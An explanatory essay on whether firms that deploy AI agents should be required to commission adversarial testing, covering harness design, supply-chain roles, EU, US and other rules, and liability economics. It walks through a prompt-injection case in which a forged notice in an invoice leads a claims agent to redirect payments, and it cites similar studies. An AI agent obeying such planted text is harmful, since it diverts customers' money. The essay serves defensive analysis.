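# Should organisations that deploy AI agents be required to commission adversarial testing?

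## Agent harnesses, the firms that deploy them, and adversarial testing

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as searching files, sending messages, changing records or spending money. Few organisations that deploy agents trained the underlying model. They use a developer's model, sometimes modify it, and run it with their own data, tools and passwords. Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, means deliberately attacking such a system so that its owner can fix the faults before someone else exploits them. Banks and software companies have paid people to attack their computer systems for decades, and regulators in some sectors require it. Whether the law should also require this testing for organisations that deploy AI agents depends partly on what the testers would attack and who can fix it.

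### What a harness does

A language model takes in text and returns text. The software that turns this text into action is called the agent harness, or sometimes a scaffold. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, uses the formula "agent = model + harness" and counts everything except the model as harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires a loop, tools, a way to manage the context (the text the model has in front of it at a given moment), and at least one control that works whether or not the model obeys. The last requirement matters most for security. Code that refuses any payment above €500 meets it, but an instruction telling the agent not to pay large sums does not, because it only works if the model obeys.

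For example, an insurer might download an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone may copy) and fine-tune it, or train it further, on its own past claims. It could then run the modified model in a harness as a claims agent that reads the claims inbox, writes to the claims database and starts payments. The harness might let payments of up to €500 through and hold larger ones for a member of staff to review.

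Suppose a customer emails an insurer about a flooded kitchen and attaches a plumber's invoice for €320. The harness assembles the context from the insurer's standing instructions, the email, a list of the available tools, and whatever it has kept from earlier work on the claim, then passes it to the model. The model returns text that includes a tool call, which is a structured request, in this case to look up the customer's policy. The request has no effect outside the model until the harness acts on it. The harness first checks whether its permission rules allow this agent to use this tool, on this record, for this amount, without human approval. If they do, the harness carries out the request, using credentials the insurer gave it, and adds the result to the context. The model then runs again on the longer text and produces its next request. After perhaps ten turns, the agent has read the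 invoice, recorded the claim and started the payment. The loop ends when the model makes no further requests or the number of turns reaches a fixed limit.

Liu, in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026), a report from the United Nations University Institute in Macau, divides the harness into eight layers. They cover the choice of model, the routing of calls to it, the context, the tools, the permissions, the sequencing of the loop, the memory and records of each session, and the controls people use to start, watch or stop the agent. Liu also separates the harness from the environment, meaning the files, websites and databases where the agent acts, and from the platform, the commercial channel that delivers it. The insurer has a decision to make at every layer, and a poor one can cause problems. If the harness saves no record of each turn, for example, nobody can work out months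 later why the agent paid a particular claim.

The choice of harness also affects how well an agent works. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a test of 50 programming tasks in which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. The difference is roughly one task against six, so the sixfold ratio deserves little weight. Liu reports a narrower spread on a different benchmark, where GPT-5.4 scored between 48.4% and 56.8% across four harnesses. Even the smaller gap means that testing the model alone does not reliably predict how the finished agent will perform, and the same concern applies to safety.

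### Who trains, supplies and runs the agent

Three parties are involved in building and using the insurer's agent. The model developer trained the original model, and the harness vendor, which may be a company or an open-source project, supplied the harness. The insurer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent in its own operations or services. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading model developers, makes much the same distinctions, and adds users and the outside services that agents visit.

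The EU's AI Act, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes it, divides the supply chain slightly differently, into providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems and deployers. A firm that assembles an agent for its own use can be both a provider of an AI system and a deployer, so a duty on "deployers" may cover different firms in different texts.

One firm can also hold every role. Anthropic trains the Claude models, supplies a harness for them called Claude Code, and is also the deployer when its own engineers use the two to write software. The insurer could instead buy nearly everything. Claims Journal's *Agentic Intelligence for Claims Dominates New Tech Launches* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company CLARA Analytics began selling what it calls "an end-to-end AI workforce" for complex casualty and workers' compensation claims. An insurer that buys such a product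 still decides whether to use it and on which claims, but it may see little of the underlying model or harness.

A deployer can change an agent by modifying the model, usually through fine-tuning, or by configuring the harness. Fine-tuning alters the model's trained parameters, and its effects on behaviour are hard to infer from the training data. Configuring the harness means writing instructions, connecting tools, handing over credentials and setting permission rules. Macedo distinguishes the two by defining a harness as engineering around a model, which leaves the model itself unchanged. The developer of an open-weight model may never learn that the insurer's version exists, and the harness vendor, though it knows its own code, has no reason to know that this customer has connected it to a payment system.

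*Generative AI Market Survey* (2026), by EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, covers 347 insurers in 25 countries. Nearly two-thirds of them already use generative AI, mostly at the proof-of-concept stage. *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that 21% of respondents fine-tune models, 38% use retrieval and 27% do neither. Retrieval counts as configuration because it adds company documents to the context without changing the model's parameters. For core processes, the insurers tend to build their own applications on third-party or open-source models, much as the imaginary insurer does. Agents were still rare, accounting for 84 of the 957 uses the survey identified, and most of those were in early development.

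The imaginary insurer gives its agents more authority than the best-documented real one does. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes a system of seven agents that has handled claims for spoiled food in Australia since July 2025. The agents check the policy, the weather and signs of fraud on claims under 500 Australian dollars, and then a human makes every payment decision. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that the company processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims fully automatically in 2025. Automation of that kind need not involve a language model, so the figure is evidence that insurers will pay small claims without a human reviewer, but not that they let agents do it.

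When several parties share a system, each can assume that another has secured it. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) finds that developers often leave security to vaguely worded prompts or to end users who cannot fully assess the risks.

### A prompt injection against the claims agent

Everything the agent reads reaches the model as text, in the same context as its instructions. Prompt injection exploits this: an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent will read, and the agent follows them. (Security specialists also speak of "direct" injection, where the user types the malicious text. The "indirect" kind is the greater worry for an insurer whose agent opens mail from strangers all day.)

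An attacker might file a small claim and hide in the attached invoice a fake notice from the insurer's finance department, telling the claims agent to replace the bank details on several other open claims. The model treats the notice as genuine and requests the changes. The permission check allows them because updating customers' bank details is part of the agent's job. Over the following days, the agent settles those claims, each for less than €500, and the money goes to the attacker without any step breaking a rule that the insurer wrote.

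*Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) studies almost this situation, in which an organisation runs an agent, possibly on its own fine-tuned model, to handle email and process payments. In one example, an employee asks the agent to pay a bill. The agent would normally fetch the bill, extract the details, verify the account, start the transfer and confirm it, but text planted in the bill inserts extra steps that direct the payment to the attacker's account. Zhu and Yang assume the attacker has a single chance to plant text and cannot intervene afterwards. This understates the threat to an insurer, since anyone may write to it as often as they like. They also cite EchoLeak, a vulnerability in a commercial product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, that could let a crafted email induce the assistant to retrieve and leak confidential company information.

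Developers try to teach models to tell instructions from data, but the NCSC, the UK's national cyber security agency, is pessimistic about this. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes current defences as attempts to add that distinction to a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". The agency suggests thinking of the model as a "confusable deputy", a program with legitimate powers that an outsider can trick into using them on the outsider's behalf. On that view, much of the protection has to come from limiting the model's powers.

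The Frontier Model Forum brief describes a rule of thumb that practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": an agent becomes especially dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The rule concerns data theft, but the claims agent can do damage with only exposure to untrusted mail and the power to move money. The model developer might reduce the risk by training the model to resist malicious passages in that mail, and the harness vendor by supplying a rule that blocks sensitive changes after the agent has read outside mail. The insurer could require a phone call before any change of bank details. The insurer is also best placed to notice the danger of combining editable bank details with small payments that nobody reviews.

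### Kinds of testing

An attack like this might come to light in several kinds of test, and laws and contracts do not always keep them apart.

The cheapest form of adversarial testing is an automated scan, in which software sends the agent a library of known attacks and records which ones work. The insurer could run thousands of doctored invoices through a copy of its system overnight and repeat the test after every update. A scan tests only the attacks in its library. More elaborate tools use a second language model to write the attacks. Zhu and Yang's system rewrites each attack based on how far the last version moved the agent along a harmful path, so an attack that nearly works can help improve the next one.

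In human red-teaming, people devise the attacks. A tester who has worked in claims might think of the bank-details trick straight away, whereas a general library of injections might never contain it. But human red-teaming takes time, and its results depend on who is on the team.

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system to find exploitable weaknesses, usually within a fixed scope and period. Testers may ignore the model and attack the server that runs the harness or the place where the harness stores its passwords. So the insurer could pass a conventional penetration test without anyone having sent its agent a hostile email. Threat-led penetration tests, which are more ambitious, take place on live systems and imitate the attackers most likely to target the organisation being tested. For an insurer, that might be an organised fraud ring working its way from a claim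 form to the payment system.

In a bug bounty, the firm makes a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid fault they report. The outsiders, rather than the firm, decide what to attack and for how long, so a lack of reports may mean that the agent is sound or that nobody has looked.

An auditor compares a firm's controls and records with a standard, and can do this without attempting an attack. The auditor could truthfully confirm that the insurer has a €500 limit and applies it to every payment, even though the attack described above would still succeed.

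Reports of adversarial tests on agents often give an attack success rate, which is hard to interpret unless they say what was counted. The rate may be the share of individual attempts that reach the attacker's goal, or the share of test cases in which at least one attempt does. If each hostile email has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 emails works is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A report could accurately give the same agent's rate as 1% per email or 63% per 100 emails, and an attacker who learns from failures would succeed more often than this calculation implies.

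### What "required to commission" leaves open

A law obliging deployers to commission adversarial testing would have to settle at least six matters, and a legislator could settle each of them lightly or heavily. For the insurer the extremes might look like this:

| Choice | Light version | Heavy version |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Firms whose agents make large payments without human approval | Every firm whose agent can change a record or send a message |
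| Object of the test | The fine-tuned model alone | Model, harness, permissions and connected systems together, in live operation |
| Tester | The insurer's own security staff | An outside firm that the regulator has approved |
| Timing | Once, before launch | Every year, and after any significant change |
| Who sees the result | The insurer's management | The regulator, with a summary for customers |
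| Consequence of a failure | An entry in the insurer's records | Repair and a fresh test before the agent may pay again |

Everything in the left-hand column is compatible with the word "required". A firm can commission work from its own staff, although the word "commission" suggests an outside tester. An outside firm that hopes for next year's contract may be little more independent than those staff. An independent tester is one whose pay, appointment and future work do not depend on a favourable result.

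The first row needs a measure of risk, and firm size is a poor one because a small broker can give an agent dangerous powers. Liu's relevant factors include the agent's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, the scope of its tools and whether its actions can be reversed. The claims agent is high-risk on most of these factors, while an agent that only answers staff questions from a handbook is not. A rule that treated the two alike would waste testers' time on the lower-risk agent.

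Deciding when to test is harder for agents than for most software. The insurer may fine-tune the model again in March, accept an update from the harness vendor in April and connect a new tool in May, and any of these could invalidate the findings of a February test. Testing after every change would solve this but could cost as much as the agent saves. A rule therefore has to specify which changes require a new test. Granting the agent a new power, such as paying suppliers, plainly should require one, but rewording a greeting to customers presumably should not, although both are edits to the harness.

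The last row depends on a definition of failure. A regulator could count any successful attack as a failure, but then nearly every firm would fail a diligent test. It could instead set a permitted attack success rate, but that would give firms a reason to choose easy attacks. According to the Frontier Model Forum brief, many agent security problems still lack standard benchmarks or methods of adversarial testing. Until such methods exist, it is easier for a law to require the insurer to fix what testers find than to require it to pass.

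## What AI laws and voluntary commitments already require

Almost no AI law yet requires a firm like the insurer to have its agent adversarially tested. Governments have written a good deal about such testing since 2023, but mostly for model developers, and much of it is voluntary.

### American promises and orders

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), begins with a commitment to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". The companies also agree to draw on independent experts and to consider the effects of tool use, which could be read generously to include agent testing. However, where the commitments concern particular models, they cover only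 those more powerful than the company's current best. They therefore don't require a signatory to test an agent it builds by putting last year's model into a new harness with access to payments. Nor do they apply to the customers who deploy a signatory's models.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each of the 16 companies on what it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53% overall but only 35% for red-teaming. Seven companies had published evidence of internal red-teaming and eight of external red-teaming. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every risk area in the commitment. Six companies, including Apple, IBM and Salesforce, scored zero on all three red-teaming indicators.

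Some of the six companies with a zero may have tested without saying so publicly, and some may have released no model powerful enough to fall within the scope. Wang and colleagues counted only public documents, and they point out that the companies had mostly not promised to publish. That defence is weaker for red-teaming than they allow, because the first commitment includes a promise to disclose red-teaming procedures in transparency reports. Nobody outside the companies could easily check whether they had tested. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), an Associated Press report carried by PBS when the first commitments were announced, noted that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

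The study is only indirectly relevant to deployers. It covers some of the most closely watched companies in the industry, and it cannot show what they would have done without the commitments. Its recommendations are more useful. Wang and colleagues argue that a commitment should specify the evidence that would satisfy it and should fit the signatory's place in the supply chain. They make the second recommendation because the White House had asked firms that largely do not develop models to protect model weights (a model's trained parameters). A testing rule copied from developers to deployers would risk the same mismatch.

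President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, added some legal force. It required developers of "dual-use foundation models", a category that included the most powerful models, to report their red-team results to the federal government, according to SC Media. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the notes to the US Code published by Counsel Stack. A further order in the Federal Register (2025) directed officials to review everything that agencies had done under it. The voluntary commitments remained in place, at least formally.

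The same administration has since taken more interest in testing. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, reports that an order of June 2026 asks AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. Participation is voluntary, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) adds that the order gives the government no power to approve or block a launch. A government assessor would be independent of the developer, but would assess the model before any deployer had connected it to anything.

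Several states have passed binding laws despite an executive order against state AI regulation, described in The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). These laws also apply to developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires published safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027 on large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). However, an auditor can check whether a developer follows its own framework without doing any adversarial testing.

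The newest international text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, is less demanding. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and set no deadlines. That qualifier means a signatory could decline nearly any test without breaking its promise.

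### Model developers under the EU AI Act

The clearest statutory duty to carry out adversarial testing is in Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced with the latest changes marked in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" must conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce those risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2026.

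Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to conduct adversarial testing, but they may use their own staff. Developers can show compliance through the voluntary general-purpose AI code of practice. Signatories agree to have independent external evaluators assess these models, unless a model is similarly safe to one already assessed or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. A developer that does not sign must demonstrate compliance to the European Commission by other adequate means.

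All of this testing concerns the model. A developer might find that its model resists most hostile emails and still know nothing about the €500 limit, the editable bank details or any other feature of the insurer's harness.

### The one-third threshold

The insurer in the example has fine-tuned an open-weight model, so it matters whether the law now treats the insurer as a model provider. Under the Commission's guidelines that would be exceptional, because a firm that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification changes the model significantly. The main indicator of a significant change is that the modification took more than one third of the computing power used to train the original.

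An invented but realistic case shows how high that is. Suppose the original model has 70 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token, which gives

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Suppose too that the insurer makes three training passes over a million past claims of 2,000 tokens each, for a total of 6 billion tokens. The number of parameters has not changed, so the ratio of computing power is the ratio of tokens, 6 billion to 15 trillion, or 0.04%. To reach one third, the insurer would need to train on 5 trillion tokens, more than 800 times as many, and no insurer has enough claims for that.

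Even a firm that passed the threshold might not have to commission adversarial testing. If it had modified an ordinary general-purpose model, it would only have to document the changes and the new training data. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, explains that the adversarial testing duty in Article 55 would apply only if the original model had systemic risk, in which case the Commission presumes that the modified version has it too. For a model at the 10^25 FLOP line, one third of the original training compute is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and few companies other than model developers would attempt a training run that large.

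Responsibility is less clear below the threshold. Orrick reads the guidelines as implying that the original developer remains responsible for the modified model unless the modifier markets it under its own name. But the Act does not require the modifier to tell the developer anything. Orrick suggests that developers write reporting duties and audit rights into their licences. That could work for a commercial model, but a developer that adds such terms to an open-weight licence may lose the Act's exemptions for free and open-source models. The developer of the insurer's model could therefore be responsible for a version it does not know about and has no practical right to inspect.

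The Commission's guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. They also leave open whether several small rounds of fine-tuning should be added together. Orrick advises firms to keep a running total, which would matter to someone who retrains a small model every month but hardly to the insurer.

A more basic limitation is that the threshold measures training compute, and the insurer uses none when it gives the agent a password to the payment system or lets it change bank details. Those decisions made the attack in the previous section possible, and would have done so even if the insurer had not modified the model. There is a fair argument for a high threshold, since thousands of firms fine-tune models and few of them could write a developer's documentation. But that argument is about models, so any requirements for the deployed agent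 have to come from the Act's other rules.

### High-risk systems and the insurer

Those other rules concern AI systems, which can include a harness as well as a model, and the strictest apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under Article 9, providers must test a high-risk system before selling it or putting it into service, against measures and thresholds set in advance. The tests must ensure that the system meets the Act's other requirements, including the Article 15 requirement that it be resilient to outsiders who try to alter its behaviour. Article 15 mentions inputs designed to make a model err, which plausibly include the forged notice in the plumber's invoice. Together, the two articles come close to a duty of adversarial testing, though neither uses that phrase or requires an outside tester.

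The duty falls on the provider, which includes a firm that builds a system for its own use under its own name. Article 25 also treats a deployer as a provider if it puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in its assessment and it affects compliance or changes the intended purpose.

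When a deployer becomes the provider in this way, the original provider must help, including by giving technical access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use. Suppliers of components must also agree in writing to give the new provider the help it needs, but the Act exempts those who publish tools under an open-source licence. An insurer that built on an open-source harness could therefore have the full duty to test without being entitled to help from the harness's publisher.

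A firm that remains only a deployer has lighter duties under Article 26, which does not require it to test the system. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and notify the provider and the authorities.

None of this applies in any case to the claims agent, which handles home insurance claims. The EU's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), issued in May, interpret the Act's list of high-risk uses, which in insurance covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. The draft leaves out motor and home insurance. It also leaves out claims management, even for health insurance, because deciding whether a claim is valid differs from assessing a customer's risk.

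The insurer's position depends heavily on what it builds and what it buys:

| What the insurer does | Its role under the AI Act | Duty to test |
|---|---|---|
| Builds the household claims agent on a fine-tuned model | Provider and deployer of a system that is not high-risk | None |
| Builds an agent that prices life insurance | Provider and deployer of a high-risk system | Must test before use |
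| Buys a life-pricing agent and follows the vendor's instructions | Deployer of a high-risk system | None, but must monitor it |
| Buys the same agent and modifies it substantially | New provider of a high-risk system | Must test before use |
| Fine-tunes a model with over a third of the original compute | Usually a provider of a general-purpose model | Adversarial testing only if the original had systemic risk |

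The Act classifies systems mainly by how their decisions can affect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, such as access to essential insurance. How exposed a system is to attackers does not decide its class. A security specialist might therefore find the order of these rows perverse, since the household agent reads mail from strangers and moves money but has no testing duty, while a pricing tool that reads no email would have one. The Commission can add uses to the list, and must then consider how autonomously a system acts and how easily someone can reverse the outcome. Those criteria would suit agents, but the Commission would also have to show a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that of the uses already listed, and small misdirected payments may not qualify.

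The high-risk rules do not apply yet either. The EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as life insurance pricing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products covered by the EU safety laws in the Act's first annex. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management. So a provider that wanted to test early would still have no official benchmark for "an appropriate level" of cybersecurity.

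### Instruments that reach deployers

The closest text to such a duty is EN 304 223, a technical standard on the security of AI models and systems that the European standards body ETSI published in late 2025. Woolslayer (2026) explains in *Europe's New AI Security Standard* that it covers organisations that develop, deploy or operate AI systems. Developers must test a system before release, and operators should test it again before deployment, including for manipulation and misuse. Organisations must also repeat evaluations of the models they use and treat a major update as a new release. For the insurer, that would mean testing before launch and after each major change, though it would have to decide which of its monthly changes were major.

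The standard encourages the use of independent testers but does not require them. Woolslayer works for HackerOne, which sells AI red-teaming, and so has an interest in reading the standard strictly. Under the UK government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, with which the standard closely aligns, operators likewise "shall" test before deployment, while operators and developers "should" use independent security testers.

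In documents of this kind, "shall" marks a requirement for claiming conformity and "should" marks a recommendation. Neither word makes adopting the document mandatory. The UK code and the ETSI standard are both voluntary, although Woolslayer expects the standard to influence audits and purchasing. For instance, a large client could write the standard into its contract with the insurer, which would make the test a contractual obligation.

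Singapore takes a similar approach in its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. The framework, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, recommends that organisations test agents before deployment. It recommends testing how an agent uses its tools and whether it follows policy, and examining the whole workflow as well as the final answer. These recommendations are not binding, but they address the insurer's problem much more directly than Article 55 does.

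The US government has set stricter AI rules for itself than for private firms. Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the Office of Management and Budget in April 2025, requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before they deploy it. The agencies are deployers in the sense used here, but the required testing concerns expected performance and risk in general, so an agency could comply without commissioning adversarial testing. A companion memorandum, M-25-22, governs what agencies ask of their suppliers. These rules would affect a private insurer only if it sold AI services to the government.

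Other rules already require some deployers to test or audit their systems. Financial regulators require insurers to test the security of their computer systems, and New York City requires employers to obtain independent bias audits of automated hiring tools, but neither rule was written to address hijacked agents.

In the UK, the proposal for a statutory duty on deployers has come from the backbenches. The government said in 2024 that it would seek legislation for developers of the most powerful models. Lord Holmes's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, a private member's bill reintroduced in the House of Lords in March 2025, is much broader. Under its principles, any business that develops, deploys or uses AI "should" test it thoroughly and transparently. The bill would also require ministers to make regulations obliging these businesses to let accredited outsiders audit their systems.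 The audit duty is therefore firmer than the testing duty, whereas the UK code has them the other way round. Private members' bills rarely become law without government support.

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, including a requirement to test models and systems before deployment and monitor them afterwards. The proposal covered deployers as well as developers, and would have required firms to assess their compliance themselves or have a third party do it. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government chose to rely mainly on existing laws instead.

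## The case for requiring deployers to commission tests

Current law does not require testing of the household claims agent, and supporters of a new requirement have to show that the insurer would test too little without one. Their case rests on four premises. First, part of the harm from a hijacked agent falls on people outside the firm. Second, those people cannot see how well the firm tested. Third, only the firm knows which tools, data and permissions its agent has. Fourth, the threat of a lawsuit is a weak incentive when victims cannot trace the harm or the firm could not pay for it.

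### Harm to people outside the firm

In the bank-details attack, customers with open claims lose first, because their money goes to someone else. The insurer presumably still owes them the money, so it bears much of that loss. But if the attacker told the agent to forward claim files instead, customers could suffer identity fraud for years, as could a neighbour whose details appear in a file but who has never dealt with the insurer. The insurer would not bear those losses, and a firm that weighs the price of a test only against its own losses leaves them out.

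Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, an entry in an economics dictionary, points out that if customers knew a product's risks perfectly, they would pay less for risky products, so firms would have the right incentive even without liability. But someone buying home insurance can compare prices and still have no way to learn whether anyone has tested the insurer's AI claims agent with a malicious invoice. Published test results might help that customer, but they would do nothing for people who buy nothing from the insurer, such as the customer's neighbour.

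### What only the deployer knows

According to Liu, testing only the model misses most risks in the harness. For example, a standard model evaluation cannot detect that an attacker corrupted an agent's stored memory two sessions earlier. Testing only the model also misses the weakness behind the bank-details attack, which neither the model developer nor the harness vendor can test for without the insurer's help. Liu therefore recommends that approval of a model not automatically authorise any harness around it, and that regulators ask under what conditions the model may act as well as which model it is.

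The insurer's staff chose their agent's permissions, but they may not have noticed what an attacker could do with them. Testing is meant to find anything they missed, and only the insurer can give testers the access they need.

### When liability is too weak

The usual legal remedy for harm to others is liability, and Shavell's basic model shows why it can work. Let x be a firm's spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h the harm. Society does best when x + p(x)h is as small as possible. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, so its expected cost is also x + p(x)h, and it chooses the right amount of care without instructions from a regulator.

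A firm's incentive to test depends on how much of the harm it would have to pay for. Suppose, with invented figures, that a test and the resulting repairs cost €50,000 and cut the yearly chance of a €10 million data leak from 3% to 2%. The expected saving is €100,000, so the test is worthwhile. But a small broker with assets of €2 million can lose no more than that, so its own expected saving is only €20,000 and it will not test. A large insurer could pay the full €10 million, but if it expects victims to trace only four in ten leaks back to it, its expected saving is €40,000 and it will not test either.

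*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) covers firms like the broker, whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. Courts can do more about the large insurer. If a firm pays for only a fraction q of the harm h it causes, raising damages to h/q restores its incentive to prevent that harm. With h at €10 million and q at 0.4, damages would be €25 million, which might persuade the insurer to test. A larger award would not change the broker's behaviour, because it could not have paid even €10 million.

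*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published 1984) sets out four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation. The case for regulation is stronger when the regulator understands the risk better than the firm does, when the firm could not pay for the harm, when the firm might escape a lawsuit, and when regulation is cheaper to administer than liability.

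Supporters' third premise, that only the deployer knows its own set-up, is ordinarily an argument for liability rather than a mandate, since a regulator that cannot see which permissions the insurer has given its agent is badly placed to say which ones to remove. A testing duty partly avoids this difficulty because it requires the insurer to find its weaknesses but lets it decide how to fix them. The regulator needs to know only that agents of this kind often have faults their owners miss.

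The insurer is a poor example of a deployer that could not pay for the harm its agent causes. Insurers hold capital to meet claims, and this one caps unreviewed payments at €500, so it could probably pay for most of what its agent might do. The argument is much stronger for small brokers and start-ups, and liability rules could even increase their share of the market. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) considers holding agents built for a particular field, as claims agents are, to a higher standard of care, and warns that well-resourced developers might then avoid building them and leave the work to companies with less money and less reliable products.

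A deployer's chance of escaping a lawsuit depends on the kind of harm. A customer whose payment never arrives will complain, so the insurer would soon hear about the bank-details theft. But a customer who discovers a fraudulent loan in her name a year later has no obvious way to connect it with a stranger's invoice. Even victims who know whom to blame may not sue, because, as Shavell notes, nobody brings a case that costs more than the harm, and a claim of €320 would not pay for much of a lawyer's time.

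Victims who do sue may struggle to prove what happened. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a way of assigning fault for harm involving AI agents, and finds it strongest where courts can reconstruct how the person and the system planned the action. Harnesses can make this difficult because they condense sessions that grow too long for the model's context, and Liu reports that at least one vendor returns the condensed version in a form people cannot read. If a claimant must prove fault, a deployer with poor records may be safer from lawsuits than one with good records. *Acting with AI* accepts that strict liability would serve victims better where the evidence is truly unavailable, so the difficulty of proving fault is also an argument for changing the liability rule.

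*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes the lack of established legal doctrine on failures by autonomous agents as an open problem. Under a negligence rule, where a firm pays only if it took too little care, this uncertainty may lead firms that fear a court's mistakes to take more care than they should.

Administrative cost is an argument against a broad mandate. Every firm covered by a testing rule must pay for it whether or not anyone is harmed, whereas liability costs arise only after harm occurs. But liability is expensive when it is used. Shavell cites estimates that put its administrative costs at a dollar or more for each dollar a victim receives.

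Shared responsibility is another reason to doubt that liability works well. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa analyse accidents that either of two parties could prevent, when neither knows what care costs the other. Care by one party reduces both parties' chance of having to pay, so each spends too little on it, and regulation does better. The insurer and the harness vendor fit this description fairly well. If the vendor blocks changes to bank details after the agent has read outside mail, the insurer's risk falls too. But the result supports imposing a duty on someone, not necessarily the deployer.

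Liability already gives firms some reason to test. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a developer's failure to do rigorous adversarial testing would be strong evidence of negligence, and a court might reason the same way about a deployer. However, a test report that lists unrepaired faults would also be strong evidence, so a firm's lawyers could reasonably worry about testing as well as about not testing. A mandate would remove the option of staying ignorant, which is perhaps its clearest advantage over liability alone.

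### Every deployer, or only some

A duty on every deployer would be simple, since nobody would have to argue about whether a particular agent qualified. Microsoft's *Establish Red Teaming Requirement for New Agent Deployments* advises firms to adopt a similar rule voluntarily, letting no new agent into production until it has passed a red-teaming scan, because some teams will otherwise skip the work. If a scan finds faults above a set severity, the team must fix them and scan again. Microsoft rates the effort as low, but assumes the firm has already set up Microsoft's scanning tool.

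Even this policy varies the depth of testing with the risk. Liu proposes the same principle for assurance in general, and the factors in that report separate three agents an insurer might run:

| Factor | Read-only search assistant | Claims agent | Coding agent with production credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Answers one staff question at a time | Settles claims up to €500 without approval | Runs long series of commands between human checks |
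| Data sensitivity | Low, if it searches only the staff handbook | High: addresses, bank details and past claims | High: passwords and possibly every customer record |
| Reversibility | Changes nothing | Staff can correct records but may not recover payments | Staff can restore deleted data only from a safe backup |
| Tool access | Search | Email, claims database and payments | Whatever the credentials permit |
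| Public exposure | None | Anyone can write to it | Indirect, through outside code and web pages |
| Reasonable duty | Documentation, perhaps a basic scan | Human-led test of the whole system | Human-led test of the whole system |

The search assistant belongs in the first column only while it searches the handbook. If the insurer connected it to the claims archive, it would read text written by strangers and could show staff private information they had no right to see. A tiered law would therefore have to classify the agent as configured and reclassify it when the configuration changed.

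The coding agent's public exposure is easy to underestimate because customers never talk to it. In March 2026 an attacker took over the account of a maintainer of axios, a free software package that developers download about 100 million times a week, and released versions that installed malware. Liu points out that coding agents routinely install such packages and, unlike a human developer, will not stop to read the list of changes. The agent can also fail without an attacker, and the risk grows with the number of steps in a task. If each step is 99% reliable and errors are independent, the agent completes 100 steps without an error only about 37% of the time.

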